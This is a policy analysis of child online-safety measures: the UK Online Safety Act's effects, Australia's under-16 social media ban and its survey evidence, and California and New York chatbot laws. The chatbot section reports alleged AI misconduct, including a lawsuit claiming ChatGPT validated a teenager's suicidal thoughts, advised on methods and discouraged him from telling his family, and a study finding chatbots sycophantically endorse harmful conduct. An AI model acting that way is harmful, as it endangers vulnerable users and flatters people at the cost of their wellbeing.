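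Those figures came from the data company Apptopia, which Ofcom's *VPN usage monitoring services* names as its supplier. For its July 2026 report, Ofcom used Similarweb instead and found 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before the duties began, with use staying high after the first spike. The older series implies a lasting increase of about 150,000 people, compared with a million in the newer one. Both are estimates based on mobile apps, and neither shows how old the users are or why they use a VPN. Ofcom now relies on the higher figures, so the lower ones don't prove that the surge faded.

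The child-safety charities Internet Matters and Childnet have asked children directly. So has the research company BMG, which surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the government in *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026).

| Survey | When | Ages | Used a VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | Before July 2025 | Under 18 | About 10% |
| Childnet | November 2025 | 8–17 | 21% |
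| Ofcom | March 2026 | 11–17 | 25% in the past six months |
| BMG | May 2026 | 11–17 | 22% in the past three months, 26% ever |

The surveys covered different ages and used different questions, so their figures don't establish that children's VPN use doubled. BMG's answers on when children started are more useful. Of those who had ever used a VPN, 54% had started in the past year, or about 14% of all the children. Another 10% of all the children had started earlier, which happens to match the Internet Matters figure. But teenagers take up VPNs as they get older regardless of the law, so the Act can't explain all of the 14%.

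Most of these children used VPNs mainly for reasons other than getting past age checks. The most common reason they gave was privacy, and 22% of VPN users said they wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. In Ofcom's survey, 5% of all children had used a VPN in the past six months for content or features meant for older people. Some children may not have admitted this, especially in BMG's survey, where a parent usually started the questionnaire and then handed over the device.

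The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, has called VPNs "absolutely a loophole that needs closing", according to PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026). Closing it would still leave children with easier ways to avoid age checks. In BMG Research's survey, 10% said they had got past an age check by changing their apparent location, but 37% had deliberately picked a site, app or game because it had no check. Giving a false date of birth was also common.

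### What children still see

The Act is meant to reduce the harm children encounter online, but there is little sign so far that it has. Ofcom surveyed 11- to 17-year-olds in spring 2025 and again that November and December. The share who remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% before the duties took effect and 73% afterwards. For the most harmful category, which includes pornography and content promoting suicide, the share was 30% before and 31% afterwards.

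Some measures improved. The share of children who had come across something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. Among children who had seen harmful content, the share who told an adult rose from 10% to 15%, as STV News reported in *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children's safety’*. But in October 2026 Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) again found no significant change in exposure nine months after the duties began. Ofcom called this "concerning", according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

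On this evidence the Act has had little effect on social media, which is different from backfiring. One likely reason is that four of the nine social media services Ofcom examined start by guessing a user's age from their behaviour, which leaves any child they mistake for an adult unprotected. Ofcom compared the number of users these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them, and in some cases the services' figures were consistently lower. Part of the gap could be due to people browsing without an account.

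### The forums that closed

Small sites began to withdraw before the duties started. The Hamster Forum said it had "always been perfectly safe" but could not meet the requirements. Richard Fairhurst, who runs a site for the Oxfordshire town of Charlbury, called the Act "a huge issue for small sites". The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against the Act, quotes both statements. Charlbury's site stayed open but dropped its forum, and Dads With Kids, a parenting forum for fathers, closed on 16 March 2025, according to the anti-censorship site Melon Farmers.

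Other cases are less certain because they involve announced plans rather than confirmed closures. The operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced that it would shut. In response, Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* argued that Britain had decided only the largest companies should run forums. Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a list kept by volunteers who preserve disappearing websites, adds three technology communities, Lobsters, Haiku and lemmy.zip, that said they would block British visitors, though some may have changed their minds.

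That makes seven named sites, three of which closed or dropped a forum. A press report quoted in Belshaw's *Dozens of small internet forums have blocked British users or shut down* put the total in the dozens. The number could be higher, since a small forum can close without outsiders noticing. But the lists come mostly from opponents of the Act and volunteers looking for closures, who had no reason to record the forums that completed their assessments and stayed open.

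Ofcom replied that it would initially concentrate on sites that pose particular risks because of their size or nature. That is sensible, and it probably means Ofcom would never have investigated the hamster forum. But the forum was still not exempt, and a cautious volunteer could reasonably want an exemption.

Most of these closures mainly burdened adults, who lost a place to talk about bicycles or software, rather than children. The closure of Dads With Kids comes closer to a backfire, because a father struggling after a separation might have found advice there that also helped his children. It is not known whether its members found another forum, though larger platforms have many parenting groups.

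### Support groups behind an age check

Age checks can also make a support group harder to reach without closing it. After July 2025, British Reddit users reported that the site asked for proof of age before they could open groups for people trying to stop drinking or smoking, and groups for people who had been sexually assaulted. Reddit's users run thousands of these groups, and some carry an adult label.

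Five of the nine social media services in Ofcom's report work roughly this way. They let everyone in and ask for proof of age only when a user tries to open material reserved for adults, which can include whole communities. This spares most people a check, but whether a user faces one depends largely on how the material is labelled. A group where survivors describe sexual assault may have the same label as a pornographic one, much as school filters have put sex education in the same category as pornography. Bereavement groups that discuss suicide and LGBTQ groups that discuss sexual health could have the same problem, though this is a prediction based on how the labels work.

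Some adults will pass an age check in a minute, but others will not want to show their face or passport to a website in order to talk about their drinking. They have some reason to be wary. In 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had been using to review appeals about age. A 15-year-old can't pass the check honestly. If she was assaulted and has told nobody, she has lost a place to ask for help, even though she is one of the people the Act should protect.

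It is unclear how often this happens, because the Reddit reports are anecdotal. They show that certain pages asked for ID, but not how many people turned back or whether they found help elsewhere. Some may have been better off with a helpline than with strangers. A platform could fix much of the problem by labelling support groups separately, since the Act does not require age checks for discussion of recovery.

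The boundary may soon get harder to draw. In its October report, Ofcom recommended adding depression content to the material the law protects children from. There is a good case for this, because a feed full of despair can hurt a depressed teenager. But a platform's software would have to distinguish posts that encourage hopelessness from posts by people who feel hopeless and want to talk about it. If it cannot, the easiest option for the platform is to hide both.

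### The suicide forum

The strongest argument for the Act's reach comes from a forum that the Molly Rose Foundation links to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Coroners have cited the forum in several reports, and it was the first service Ofcom investigated under the Act. Ofcom found guides to suicide methods there, some of which had been up for years. The forum's operator had pinned or reposted many of these guides.

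The US-based operator tried several times to set up a *geoblock*, which turns away visitors whose internet address is in a given country. Ofcom found these attempts ineffective or inconsistent. In May 2026 it fined the operator £950,000 and said it was preparing to ask a court to block the site. The operator then closed a gap that had let registered British users log in without a VPN. In a July update, Ofcom (2026) said that the vast majority of people in Britain could no longer open the forum and that major search engines had removed links to it.

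Ofcom can go no further under the present law, because a court can order internet providers to block a site only while the site is breaking the rules, and the forum now complies. The operator has not paid the fine, and anyone with a VPN can still get in. But a block may still save lives if it stops someone in a crisis from finding instructions. Nobody has yet estimated its effect on deaths, which would be hard to do because suicides have many causes and the forum accounts for a small share of them.

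The hamster forum closed before anyone had asked it to do anything, while the suicide forum resisted for more than a year and still hasn't paid its fine. Other foreign sites have resisted too. Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* describes how the message board 4chan asked an American court to rule that Ofcom's demands have no force in the United States. A threat of fines works best on people who worry about breaking the law, and Ofcom could reduce the harm to small, low-risk forums by telling them plainly that a short assessment is enough.

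### Safer defaults: the Children's Code

Britain had already tried a gentler approach with the Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has enforced since September 2021 under data-protection law. The code covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. It asks companies to set children's accounts to high privacy by default, switch off location tracking, and avoid designs that nudge children into giving up more data. A company that is unsure which users are children can apply the same standards to everyone.

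In the months around the deadline, Instagram made new accounts for younger teenagers private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening. Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, later counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, with a peak in 2021. His study came from a research centre run jointly by the London School of Economics and 5Rights, the charity that had campaigned for the code. The timing suggests the code influenced these changes, although American politicians were pressing the same companies at the time.

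Wood counted companies' announcements, which show that the products changed but not whether children slept better or met fewer predators. Teenagers can also reverse many of the settings. But default settings do not send users to other sites or close support groups, and where a company applies them to every user, a child gains nothing by lying about her age. They are therefore much less likely to backfire than an age limit. However, the code does little for a child whom an adult is already threatening, or for one who goes looking for a suicide forum.

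### An age limit of 16

The government decided that defaults and content rules were not enough, and in June 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses, it announced that it would follow Australia in keeping under-16s off social media. Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under 16s* reports that nine in ten parents supported the idea. The regulations reached Parliament on 8 December, and from 26 May 2027 platforms will have to use highly effective checks to stop under-16s from holding accounts. According to the culture department's announcement, *Childhood first* (DCMS, 2026), the government expects the ban to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Reddit and Discord, among others. Messaging apps and services mainly for education, health or music will stay open to children.

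The new rules borrow from the Children's Code. They apply to platforms that show users other people's posts and have an infinite feed or "persuasive features" such as visible likes and disappearing stories. A platform that removes those features can keep its younger users, as Self (2026) explains in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the government plans to turn overnight curfews on and autoplay off by default, but users will be able to change these settings.

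Checking for 16 may be harder than checking for 18, since few 15-year-olds have a driving licence or a credit card and many sites will have to estimate ages from faces. Even checks for 18 have not clearly kept teenagers off dating apps. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three largest apps, the same share as in May, even though the apps Ofcom examined had brought in age checks for 18. The samples were small, at 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December, and the apps have tightened their checks since then.

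Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrats' culture spokesperson, warned that children would "simply move to smaller and potentially more harmful platforms that escaped the ban". BMG found that 37% of children had already chosen a service because it had no age check, which makes this a serious concern. Ofcom will publish the list of platforms in May 2027. A short list would spare volunteer forums another round of legal uncertainty, but it would also leave more platforms open to a 14-year-old who loses her Instagram account.

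## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

Australia's age limit for social media accounts, the first of its kind, took effect on 10 December 2025, and Britain plans to follow with its own in 2027. Surveys from the Australian ban's first six months found that most under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, so the ban is a poor test of how losing social media affects children.

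### Who has to do what

The law requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, thinks it covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Only a court can settle whether that list is right. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt. Platforms initially faced a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million.

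Neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty. But parents cannot give permission for an account, as Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues point out in *Why Bans Fail* (2026), so they have less formal say than American parents have under COPPA.

The ban applies only to accounts, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube or read Reddit without logging in, if the platform allows it. The law lets platforms choose how to check ages, but eSafety warned them that a self-declared age would not be enough.

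### Why so many children kept their accounts

The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) has the largest sample of under-16s of the three early evaluations. The regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, along with a parent of each, shortly before the ban, and surveyed a quarter of them again in March and April 2026. The results cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

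The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Account ownership fell most on YouTube, from 33.2% to 23.3%, while the changes on Instagram and Facebook were small enough to be chance. The share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9% before the ban to 81.5% three months into it.

| Late 2025 | March–April 2026 | Share of all children |
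|---|---|---|
| Had an account | Still had one | 37% |
| Had an account | Used a platform without one | 10% |
| Had an account | Used no restricted platform | 3% |
| Had no account | Had one | 5% |
| Used a platform without an account | Did the same | 20% |
| Used no restricted platform | Did the same | 7% |

The other 18% changed in other ways or gave unclear answers. Only 3% of the children, about 24, gave up their accounts and stopped using the platforms. About three times as many lost or closed their accounts but kept using the platforms, either logged out or on someone else's account. The law allows watching while logged out, so children could still spend a lot of time on platforms that comply fully.

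eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and allowed several answers. Half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The account listed a false age of 16 or over for 37.1%, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Parents had helped 10.9% to get round the limit. Only 7.4% cited a VPN, which is about 26 children, or 3% of the whole sample.

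Some of the false ages may date from before the ban, when children lied to get past the usual minimum age of 13. eSafety's figures do not separate these from false ages given since the ban.

eSafety concludes that the platforms' failure to check ages was the main reason children kept their accounts. A regulator that may take those platforms to court has an interest in saying so, but its finding has independent support. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed.

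### How many teenagers stayed away

The second evaluation, published in the medical journal BMJ, was *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 436 adolescents before the ban and 408 of them again about three months after it began. About 310 of the 408 were under 16. More than 85% of these under-16s had used a restricted platform in the previous week, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19%, depending on age, had used a fake account, and 2% to 3% had used a VPN, which matches eSafety's figure.

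The study estimated the ban's effect using a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it, assuming they are otherwise alike. A teenager a month short of 16 should resemble one who turned 16 last month, except that the ban applies only to the first. The study found no detectable difference in daily use of social media between the two groups.

But only 87 teenagers were close enough to their 16th birthday to be included in that comparison. The 95% range for the difference ran from 92 percentage points in one direction to 83 in the other, which rules out almost nothing. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of daily use, but a new law with patchy enforcement was unlikely to reduce use that much.

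Their raw figures allow a cruder comparison. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Difference-in-differences gives

(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points

That would be a large effect. However, the older group had only about 100 members, its use may have risen for age-related reasons, and Barnes and colleagues did not plan or report this calculation. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. The BMJ study is stronger evidence that most under-16s stayed on the platforms than that the ban had no effect on how often they used them.

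Bursztyn and colleagues, the third team, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April 2026. A little under half were 14 or 15. Of these younger teenagers, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of the 16- to 18-year-olds. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, the share who complied was

1 − 63.8/87.1 = 27%

The result depends on the comparison group. Social media use rises with age, and only 81% of the 16-year-olds had used a restricted platform. Comparing against them alone lowers the estimate to 21%, while comparing against American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had used one, raises it to 35%. "Compliance" here means not using the platforms at all, so a 15-year-old who watched one YouTube video while logged out counts as a non-complier, although neither she nor YouTube has broken any rule.

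The revised version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) puts compliance at about 25% in the spring and about 5% in a second round two months later, in June. A summary by the Max Planck Society, where one of the researchers works, gives 27% and 6% (*Social media*). It also says that past-week use among 14- and 15-year-olds rose from 64% to 92%.

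Reported sample sizes differ. The April version of the paper lists 835 teenagers, 507 in the main survey and 328 in a companion survey. The Max Planck Society gives roughly 970 for the same months, and a policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues gives "roughly two thousand". The June round had 792 respondents, of whom 423 had also taken part in the spring. Only 93 of the 14- and 15-year-olds answered both times. Compliance also fell sharply among those 93, so a change in who answered cannot fully explain the drop.

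The ban's failure probably doesn't explain all of the 28-point rise in use among the younger group either. If the researchers calculated compliance as they had before, a figure of 6% when 92% of the younger group were using the platforms implies that about 98% of the comparison group were using them too. That would be a rise of about 11 points from 87% in the spring among teenagers whom the ban does not affect, which leaves about 17 of the 28 points for the ban's failure to explain. The season or a change in the survey could account for the rest. Compliance very likely fell between April and June, but it may have fallen by less than the reported drop from a quarter of teenagers to one in 20.

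### Why compliance might unravel

Bursztyn and colleagues had predicted a fall. They start from the fact that a social network is worth more to a teenager when her friends are on it. She would be lonely if she left Snapchat by herself, but would have little reason to stay if nearly everybody else left. Each teenager therefore has a threshold, the share of peers who would have to comply with the ban before she would too.

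Let *x* be the share of teenagers complying now, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower, meaning they are willing to comply when they see *x* of their peers doing so. If *F*(*x*) is larger than *x*, more teenagers are willing to comply than currently do, and compliance grows. If it is smaller, some of those complying see too few others doing the same and stop. Compliance settles where *F*(*x*) equals *x*.

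Suppose that 27 teenagers out of 100 have left the platforms, but only 20 are content to stay off when 27 have left. Seven return. Now 20 have left, and perhaps only 17 are content with that, so three more return. The decline stops when the number who have left equals the number willing to stay away at that level. (The figures of 20 and 17 are invented.)

The researchers estimated the real thresholds by asking the 328 teenagers in the companion survey what share of their peers would have to comply before they did. The average answer among 14- and 15-year-olds was 68%. They believed that about 30% were complying, so underestimating how many others had left does not explain why they stayed on the platforms. The researchers calculated from the distribution of answers that compliance would settle at about 15%. Of those who were complying, 42% said they would stop if only a third of their peers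 complied.

The survey answers suggest that the ban would not sustain itself even if compliance reached two-thirds. That figure, which readers of news coverage could easily mistake for a tipping point, is an average threshold. A tipping point would be a compliance level above which the share of teenagers willing to stay off social media exceeds the share already off. The answers show no such level above 15%. Even if strict enforcement pushed compliance to 80%, fewer than 80% would be willing to stay off at that level, so compliance would fall once enforcement eased. High compliance could last only if enforcement continued or teenagers' thresholds came down.

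Concern about popularity may be keeping the thresholds high. In the companion survey, 44% of respondents said teenagers who complied were less popular than those who didn't, and only 5% said they were more popular. The age limit also divides school classes. On average, 15-year-olds reported that nearly four in ten of their classmates were already 16 or over, and so could use Instagram openly.

The June results fit this account in one respect. According to the Max Planck Society, half of the teenagers in that round said they had left at least one platform and come back once they realised most others were still using it. Compliance fell, as the model predicted, but to well below the predicted 15%. The model's main input is also hypothetical, and people are often poor judges of what they would do in a situation they have never been in. The strong link between teenagers' own use and their close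 friends' use is less hypothetical, but it could arise because similar teenagers become friends.

Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the subject. Bursztyn runs a company that makes "digital wellness" tools, and Duckworth advises it and owns shares. The company had no role in the research. Still, the paper suggests, among other things, limiting time on the platforms rather than banning accounts. It reports that 72% of under-16s would prefer an app with time limits to a ban, which is unsurprising because time limits are the milder rule.

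### Messaging, games and chatbots

Children in eSafety's survey said they used social media as often as before, but they also did more of some other things online, as would be expected if many had left social media. The share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Pinterest, which is not on eSafety's list, rose from 16.6% of children to 21.8%, but use of Reddit, which is on the list, also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%.

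The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of the ban from those of getting older. Australia's school year begins around the end of January, between the two rounds, and some children probably got their first phone when they started secondary school. Barnes and colleagues also found that more adolescents reported an increase in messaging than a decrease, but this was true across age groups, apparently including those too old for the ban. Some children probably replaced some social media use with messaging, but much of the increase may have happened without the ban.

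Even if the ban caused the whole shift, moving from TikTok to a group chat with classmates is not obviously a harm. A shift to AI companions would worry many parents more, but eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots, assistants or companions. In the BMJ study, 23% to 40% of respondents, depending on age group, said they were spending less time with AI companions since the ban began, while 8% to 12% said they were spending more.

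These two results are evidence against the idea that a social media ban immediately sends children to chatbots. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a ban that works, because most of the children still had TikTok or YouTube and few needed a chatbot as a replacement. Similarly, American viewers of pornography had little reason to try obscure sites while XVideos stayed open. The 13% of children in eSafety's survey who went from having an account to having none would be a better group to study. eSafety plans to compare children who kept accounts with those who lost them when it has larger samples.

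### What parents no longer knew

One of eSafety's findings points to a possible backfire. Among parents whose children said they had used social media in the past four weeks, 23.3% were unaware of this use before the ban, and 33.3% were unaware three months later. The share who were certain that their child used social media fell from 67.6% to 52.2%. The increase in unaware parents appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12.

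A parent is the most obvious person for a child to turn to for help. Suppose a man on Snapchat persuades a 12-year-old to send him a picture and then threatens to show it to her school. A parent who knows she uses Snapchat might notice something is wrong, or might already have told her what to do. A parent who thinks the ban has removed her from Snapchat is less likely to ask about it. The girl may also believe that telling her parents means admitting to something illegal, even though the law doesn't punish her. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 22% of the teenagers under the ban thought it carried personal consequences.

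There are less worrying explanations. Some parents may have assumed that the law had worked. Others may no longer count watching a few videos without an account as using social media, although the question named YouTube. Others may not want to say in a government survey that their child is still on TikTok. In the last two cases, parents' answers would have changed more than their knowledge. Parents' awareness of messaging, games and chatbots did not decline, so they had not become less attentive in general. eSafety also found no significant change in family conflict over technology, or in how much parents helped with problems such as boredom and friendships.

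To show that the ban backfired this way, researchers would have to find that children were hiding more from their parents and getting less help as a result. The three-month survey left measuring most online harms to a later round. A ten-point rise is large enough that the government could reasonably act before then. It could, for instance, tell parents that their children may well still have accounts, and tell children that they won't be in trouble with the law if they ask for help.

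### Teenagers who depend on online friends

Most children in eSafety's survey (65.4%) thought the ban had made no difference to them. Overall figures like this could easily miss a small group who lost a great deal. A gay 14-year-old in a remote town may have no one nearby to confide in and know his closest friends only by their usernames. If he loses his account, he may not have the phone numbers he needs to keep talking to them on WhatsApp, as classmates could. He can still read support forums that are open to visitors, but he can't post questions there.

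The three evaluations provide almost no evidence about teenagers like him. eSafety's follow-up included at most 15 trans or gender-diverse children, and eSafety postponed analysing results for LGBTQ children, disabled children and those in regional or remote areas until it has larger samples. In the BMJ study, 70 of the 436 adolescents lived outside major cities, too few for a useful separate estimate. None of the three studies measured demand at youth helplines. Helpline records would be worth examining, although a rise in calls could mean either that more children were in distress or that more of them were turning to a counsellor instead of a forum.

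The closest evidence comes from Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that teenagers who complied with the ban reported less pressure to check their phones and more good time with family and friends, but also more boredom and more difficulty keeping up with friends. Overall, these changes might be good for a popular teenager but could be very bad for one whose friends are all online. If enforcement improves, more teenagers who rely on online friends will lose their accounts.

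Children who stay on the platforms by giving a false age or borrowing a parent's account may also lose the protections of a teenager's account, which a 14-year-old could open with her real age before the ban. The evaluations did not measure how often this happened or whether it harmed anyone.

### Enforcement in the first year

The government's main defence is that the platforms have not yet done what the law requires. At the end of March 2026, eSafety published a compliance report and said it was moving towards enforcement. According to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), the regulator's research that month found seven in ten underage children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok.

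In June the government proposed a bill to double the maximum fine and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the maximum had risen to A$109.2 million and eSafety could question current and former employees, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA (2026, *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube*). ABC News still gave the lower maximum in November.

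Communications minister Anika Wells said in October that the commissioner was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Days later, Meta also faced a class action over alleged harm to children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*).

Meta said on 6 December that it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s since the law took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That is about twice the number that figures from eSafety's first survey would give. In the survey, 23.5% of children aged 10 to 15 had an Instagram account they had used in the past year and 14.7% had a Facebook one, which comes to roughly 760,000 accounts among Australia's two million or so children of that age. Some children may have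 had several accounts or forgotten old ones, some may have opened new accounts that Meta then removed too, and Meta may have mistaken some older users for children. The total therefore doesn't show how many children are off the two platforms.

The law also faces a constitutional challenge. In November, Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, argued in the High Court that the law restricts political communication. A government lawyer replied that the restriction was modest and justified. Wells told reporters that the government was defending a child's right "to be free from harm".

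Weak enforcement explains much of the ban's poor start, since half of the children who kept accounts said a platform had not asked their age. But the law itself is also part of the problem. Barnes and colleagues suggest that it may need to define "reasonable steps" more precisely. Better age checks also won't stop children from watching while logged out. To prevent that, the government would have to extend the ban from accounts to viewing.

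### The argument for waiting

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government has also compared the ban to minimum drinking ages. Many teenagers drink, but few people conclude that shops should sell them alcohol. The comparison is partly fair, because a drinking age can delay a habit and help parents say no even if many 17-year-olds break it. However, a shop assistant can look at the customer at every sale, while a platform that accepts a false age once may never check again.

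Early signs suggest that the ban is helping some parents to say no. In eSafety's survey, the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Among children, agreement that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. About two-thirds of parents supported the restrictions both before and after they began.

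Bursztyn and colleagues, by contrast, think the social environment has barely changed. The two teams studied different ages, which may explain part of the disagreement. eSafety found the fall in pressure particularly among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. A 15-year-old with 300 followers has a lot to lose by leaving, but a 10-year-old who has never had an account may not miss one, especially if her friends don't have one. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that younger children may grow up with lower thresholds, although older teenagers could still draw them in.

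Some of the benefits may therefore take years to appear, and the lack of significant change in children's wellbeing after three months is weak evidence either way. eSafety scheduled further surveys for mid-2026, late 2026 and late 2027, and Barnes and colleagues planned a second follow-up for December 2026. A child who turned 10 on the day the ban began will turn 16 in December 2031, four years after eSafety's last planned survey.

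## Chatbot safety laws in California and New York

In 2025 and 2026, California and New York passed laws on how chatbots may behave towards children, whereas Australia's ban regulates who may hold an account. The strictest of these state laws take effect in 2027, so the claims below about their effects are inferences from their wording and from how companies responded to older laws.

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Connecticut also has one. Two federal bills, the CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act, would set national rules, but neither has become law. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors.

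### The deaths that prompted the laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personas. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists these and other cases, including that of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

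A law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered Raine's case, because he used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that people also use for homework and recipes.

Legislators were also worried about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. But users trusted such chatbots more and wanted to use them again, so without a law, companies have a commercial reason to keep them sycophantic.

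### California: SB 243, a veto and Adam's Law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

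A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached Governor Gavin Newsom at about the same time. It would have prohibited offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

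On the wording of the bill, he had a point. A chatbot's replies vary, and no amount of testing can prove that it will never produce a bad one. Suppose that one conversation in a million with a child goes wrong in a way the bill listed (an invented figure). Over ten million conversations, the company should expect about ten failures, and the chance of having none is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.005%

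Even a careful company could therefore foresee some bad replies, so the only certain way to comply would be to keep children from using its chatbot. A court might have read "foreseeably capable" more leniently, but the company's lawyers would have had to advise it before any court ruled.

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, replaced that test with a duty to take "reasonable measures". Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists 14 behaviours that operators must try to prevent when the user is a child, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and a child can use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only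 a parent can change these settings.

Operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot or substantially change an existing one. Outside audits start by 2029, though companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

SB 1119 appears to leave a six-month gap in the special duties towards known minors. It repeals the duties in SB 243, including the reminder every three hours, and sets no delayed date for doing so, so the repeal should take effect on 1 January 2027. The stronger duties that replace them start on 1 July.

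### New York: twelve barred features

New York's first chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, direct users to crisis services and regularly remind them they are talking to a machine, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

The second law goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, nine weeks before it takes effect. As passed by legislators, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars 12 features. These include plainly dangerous ones, such as promoting suicide, producing sexually explicit material or urging a child to keep conversations secret, but the list also covers ordinary parts of conversation. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, imply that it has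 a personal or professional relationship with them or ask unprompted about their emotions. It also may not present anything as its own opinion, which on a strict reading would prevent it from telling a pupil which of two essay drafts it preferred.

| | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet a user's social needs | Almost any conversational AI |
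| Standard | Reasonable measures against 14 behaviours | Ban on 12 features |
| Flattery | Excessive praise, out of proportion to the context | Any flattery or sycophancy |
| Memory | Off by default, except for information needed for the child's safety | No use of health or personal information from earlier sessions |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |
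| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents | The attorney general |
| In force | Mostly from July 2027 | January 2027 |

### Escaping a broad definition

New York's law applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes ChatGPT, but also AI maths tutors and apps that help children practise Spanish. The Business Council, a New York business lobby, objects in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill has no exemption for education. It argues that children from poorer families, who may use an AI tool in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew these products.

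The cheapest way for the maker of a maths tutor to comply may be to qualify for one of the exemptions. New York exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, or for research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". It is unclear whether tutoring counts as research or technical assistance. If it does, the company has a strong reason to make its tutor unable to discuss anything except maths. If a girl then told the tutor that her stepfather hits her, it might reply that it can only help with maths.

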